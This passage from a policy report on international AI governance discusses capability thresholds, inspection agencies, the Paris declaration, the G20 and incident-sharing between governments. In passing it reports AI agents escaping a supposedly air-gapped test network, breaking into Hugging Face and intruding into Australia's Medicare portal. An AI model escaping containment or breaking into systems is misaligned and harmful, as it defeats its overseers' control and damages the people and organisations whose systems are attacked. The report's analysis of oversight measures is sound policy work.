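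### Capability thresholds as triggers

The institution proposed in the Call for Control would convene states when a model reached a certain level of ability, regardless of how much computing power its training had used. This avoids the problem of the shrinking numbers in the table above, but it brings back the difficulties of testing, because a model's score varies between laboratories in a way that eight kilograms of plutonium does not.

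OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. It wants developers to agree on limits that they may pass only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations to set common benchmarks.

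Testers can calculate perplexity without designing a new hacking or biology task for each generation of models. But they need a text that none of the models saw in training, and a fair way to compare models that divide text into different pieces. Perplexity also reveals little about particular dangers, since two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned to use hacking tools. It could serve as a rough measure of progress, but governments would still need tests for specific dangers.

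Suppose states agree to meet whenever an agent completes a simulated attack on a company's network in half of its runs. A developer reports such a result before release, and two national institutes repeat the test. The states then meet within a week to compare the results and discuss their defences. Since a meeting takes little effort, they could set the threshold low and accept some false alarms. They would need much stronger evidence if crossing the threshold automatically blocked the model's release.

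The developer might avoid the meeting by not running the test or by running it badly. A computing threshold could guard against this by making tests compulsory for every model above a certain size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that combines the two ideas. Training above a set amount of computing would require audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This would use existing testers, but today's institutes have no power to pause development.

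### The argument for an agency

Supporters of an inspectorate give different reasons, but a complete argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Frontier AI could do grave harm in countries that had no part in developing it.
2. Competition stops companies and governments from taking enough care on their own.
3. They would take more care if they could see that their rivals were doing so too.
4. Inspectors could show them this without giving away too many secrets.
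5. The United States and China would let the inspectors in.

The 400 scientists and the leaders who signed the Call believe the danger crosses borders. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of existential risk. The scientists partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun's explanation is a good reason to be careful with predictions of extinction, but a weak objection to inspection. Chernobyl was also an engineering failure, and inspectors can find bad engineering.

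People in the industry agree with the claim about competition. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their view that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI also cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Large developers may also benefit from rules that bind their rivals, so their support doesn't prove that an agency would serve everyone else.

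Others think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing EU law and laws against hacking. He expects the recklessness would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

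Spielkamp has the better case for the next year or two, because prosecutors and regulators already exist and an international inspectorate doesn't. But EU enforcement would not show the American or Chinese government what the other country's laboratories were doing, so it would do little to reassure either government if it believed the other was racing ahead in secret. Governments can enforce their existing laws while they negotiate an inspectorate.

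It is uncertain whether proof of one government's restraint would lead others to show restraint. It would help a government that wants to slow down but fears being the only one to do so. But a government that wants to be ahead might speed up once inspectors had shown that its rival was slowing down. Proof of restraint is therefore more likely to encourage restraint on containment, where precautions are a relatively small burden, than on limits to capability.

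Secrecy is a serious problem for inspectors in any field. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the government, which gave later critics of inspection a good example. AI secrets are also easier to take, since an inspector might remember a training method that saves a rival months of work. Shavit's approach would limit the danger by letting inspectors check records of a training run without taking the model's weights. Inspectors could also work on the developer's machines and leave with only an agreed result. Neither measure would satisfy a military laboratory, which might not want to reveal that a model exists.

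The weakest assumption behind an inspection agency is that countries would consent to it. President Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and he opposes global AI regulation. Stubb counters that guardrails would benefit both the United States and China. The nuclear precedent only partly supports him. The five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed don't have to accept IAEA safeguards, though they voluntarily open some civilian sites. An AI treaty with the same exemption would allow inspections in countries such as Norway but exclude most of the developers that worry people.

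Great powers have occasionally let rivals inspect them. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty came 41 years after the Baruch Plan and covered missiles too large to hide easily. The United States and China also accept chemical inspections, but an American law lets the president refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security. These cases suggest that great powers may consent to narrow checks on things inspectors can count, but are much less likely to accept open-ended access.

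An agency could also entrench the companies that are already ahead. In 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would let them capture the industry. India has made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a nuclear device before a fixed date.

A high threshold would keep the burden off small firms at first. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶-operation run would cost about $140 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford an inspection. But if the agency lowered its threshold to match a threefold annual fall in training costs, after four years it would be inspecting runs that cost less than $2 million. Falling training costs therefore make the agency's work harder and strengthen the objection about incumbents.

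If governments want to try inspection, checking the air gap in the scientists' letter may be the best place to start. Inspectors could trace cables, look for wireless equipment and try to send a message out of the test network. They would not need to see the model's weights or agree on how dangerous it was. They could find a route to the internet from a network the developer believed was closed, which is how some of the agents got out in 2026. These checks would not address stolen copies or undeclared sites.

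## Whether small groups of countries or all of them should decide

Common tests, warnings and inspections need rules, and governments disagree about who should write those rules. A small group can agree on a text within weeks, but the countries left out haven't consented to it and may ignore it. A universal body such as the UN can speak for and reach every country, but it moves slowly because it has so many governments to persuade. Governments tried both routes in 2026, with a UN meeting in Geneva in July and a declaration by a few countries and AI developers in Paris in November.

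### Who is needed, who is entitled and who can block

People arguing about membership often mix up who must take part for a measure to work, who is entitled to a say in it, and who can stop it. For example, a rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release would cover most of today's leading models if only the United States and China applied it. But people in Peru could be harmed if the tests missed something, so Peru has a claim to be heard even though the rule would work without Peru's participation.

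Who can block the rule depends partly on how a group votes. If each government had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, nine governments would all accept it about 91% of the time (0.99⁹), but 193 would all accept it only about 14% of the time (0.99¹⁹³). Governments often follow their allies, so the real gap is probably smaller, but unanimity still gets harder as a group grows.

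The UN General Assembly can avoid this problem by voting, as it did when it appointed the UN Panel over American objections. But its resolutions don't bind anyone, so the United States can lose a vote and still refuse to cooperate. If a measure can't work without a particular country, that country has a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN presented it as the first time that every country had "a seat at the table". The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and access to AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that a universal agreement on safety alone would be hard to reach, because many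 governments would want something else in return.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The Dialogue can't adopt rules, so its co-chairs write a summary instead. After the second session, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to look for "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for AI governance.

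Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports. That week the UN also launched a commission on AI, which can't make rules. Its more than 40 hand-picked members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The American and Chinese governments are not on it, and an open letter complained that it had no members from civil society or universities. Even within the UN, then, a smaller group can leave out both the states it needs most and people who think they should have a say.

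### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a fairly small group of countries and a narrow subject. At Bletchley Park in 2023, nearly 30 governments agreed to set up a scientific network to follow advances in AI, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*. That summit and the one in Seoul in May 2024 both focused on the safety of the most capable models.

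More than 100 countries sent representatives to the February 2025 summit in Paris, which was renamed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Its final statement covers subjects such as AI's energy use and effects on jobs. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson calls the statement vague and says it did almost nothing for safety.

Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* counted 61 signatories to the Paris summit's declaration on artificial intelligence, including China and India, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counted 58. The United States and Britain did not sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

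India named the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit". According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the French president opened his speech there with the story of a Mumbai street vendor who could not open a bank account ten years earlier and now accepts digital payments.

The wider membership probably helped shift the agenda from safety to development, since poorer countries had more reason to discuss access to AI than control of models they don't make. But the hosts had their own aims too. Macron used the 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of investment in France, so even a small meeting in Paris might have focused mostly on growth.

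### The G7 and the Paris declaration

The G7 is much smaller than the summits, but its members still struggled to agree on AI safety. Its digital ministers, meeting in Paris in May 2026, acknowledged only "certain risks" from AI, including misuse, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The French minister, Anne Le Henanff, considered it a success that the United States had accepted the need to discuss AI's energy use. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

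On 17 June the G7 leaders met the heads of AI laboratories in Évian. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) describes Macron's meeting of 9 November as a continuation of those talks. Leaders of eight other countries took part, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the UN, the OECD and seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, in which governments and developers made promises. The table is based on the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

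| Subject | Promise | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | No tests or thresholds named |
| Outside evaluators | Developers support evaluation by qualified independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Results | Publication in a standard format and a shared public repository | Only findings that aren't sensitive |
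| Shutdown | Developers install mechanisms to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Warnings | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | No deadline, and no definition of a serious incident |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

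The shutdown promise covers internal use, such as the test from which agents broke into Hugging Face. The signatories also commit to early warning in general, but for particular incidents they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That leaves a company free to decide which government to tell and when.

It isn't clear who signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, plus ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three countries may have joined later, since the declaration was open to new signatures, or the Dutch page may simply list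 who attended. The French and Dutch versions of the text include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, Stanciuc reports. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two leading AI powers, and how anyone will enforce them. The declaration sets no timetable, penalties or date for another meeting. The signatories agreed quickly, partly by leaving the difficult points open, which universal bodies often do too in order to agree.

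### The G20 as a middle course

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States, China and India, so the states that matter most for frontier AI are members. It also has far fewer governments to persuade than the UN. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, with a summit in Miami in December, and Britain takes over for 2027.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact's core principle would be that humans always retain control over AI systems. It would also call on developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their safeguards. The British government said UK AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting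 in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Burnham said waiting until then would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

American opposition is a bigger obstacle than the date. Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects the global rules Britain is seeking. A group's host can also try to exclude a member. In November 2025 Trump said that South Africa, a full member of the G20, would not be invited to the Miami summit.

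### What the main powers want

The United States would rather deal with China directly than accept binding global rules. This suits it because its companies lead the field, so countries in a wider forum would mostly ask it for concessions. Bessent's presence at the Paris meeting suggests that the United States still wants to hear what others are planning.

China presents itself as the defender of broad membership, and has been less keen on small groups that it doesn't lead. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and promised to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Many governments want what China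 is offering, but an organisation based in Shanghai would also help China set the agenda and win customers for its models.

The European Union depends less on either route because it has the AI Act, though the European Commission signed the Call for Control. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, but the Élysée's list of participants includes no representative of the EU itself.

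Developing countries have different interests, but many share a complaint about being left out. One speaker at a UN event on cybersecurity in July 2026 said that most states might have felt "a little bit left aside" in debates about AI, according to a UN transcript. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, argued in Geneva that AI is too consequential for a few to shape. This is a strong argument for giving countries a say in rules that affect them, but a weaker one for delaying every safety measure until they all agree.

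### Sharing reports of incidents

Decisions by small groups of countries and decisions by all countries are easiest to compare using a single policy, such as an agreement between governments to warn each other when an AI agent breaks into computers abroad.

The United States would be indispensable because it has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, whose logs can show what an agent did. China would be indispensable for the same reason with its own developers. The Paris signatories have promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not from the U.S. government, which can overrule both companies. It restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and could presumably also restrict what American companies tell foreigners about an incident.

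Developers don't have logs of what downloaded models do, so the first useful report about an agent may come from any country where it attacks a hospital or rents a server. A group of nine countries would miss many of those reports. Its members would also be less safe, because agents could keep running in countries that had received no warning.

A country excluded from a small group could learn of an intrusion late, as Australia did with the one into its Medicare portal. Australia belongs to the International Network and signed the Call for Control, but neither requires anyone to warn it. The Paris Call would not have helped much either, because Australia is on neither list of signatories and the text doesn't require a company to notify the country where the harm occurred. With earlier notice, Australian officials could have closed the gap and checked for other intrusions months sooner.

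A warning system can include every country and still be fast. If 193 states warned each other directly, they would need 18,528 separate links (193 × 192 / 2), compared with 36 for nine states. If all 193 reported to one office that passed the warnings on, they would need only 193 links. The IAEA does this for nuclear accidents. Governments have to negotiate such a system once, but warnings can then go out without a vote.

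Secrecy is the best reason to share some information only within a smaller group. A report that describes an unrepaired software flaw would almost certainly leak if it went to 193 governments, and some of them might exploit the flaw. The office could send every country a short warning and give the technical details only to those able to repair the flaw. Countries that didn't receive the details would have to trust those that did, and might stop reporting if they got too little in return. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2007 for much the same reason.

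### Starting small and letting others in

Small groups have written rules for the rest of the world before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. These talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. It could act without the buyers' consent because its members controlled the supply, but many developing countries resented it as a cartel. It now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so it has some of the problems of a large body. India has been trying to join since 2016, but China and other members have opposed it.

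Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, in September 1987. China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every UN member is a party. The parties could also restrict trade with countries that stayed out, so the fund was not the only incentive to join.

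A small group of countries working on AI could follow the example of the parties to the ozone treaty by admitting any country that accepts its duties and paying for the emergency teams and training that poorer members need to act on a warning. This would address the priority governments set out in their submissions to the Global Dialogue. Open membership would work well for incident reports, because each new member adds information the group would otherwise lack.

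A small group would work less well for limits on frontier models. The nuclear exporters who met in London controlled most of the supply when they began, while the governments on the Paris lists control only a small part of frontier AI. Adding dozens of countries without major developers would make such limits more legitimate but would not bring in the two countries whose participation matters most.
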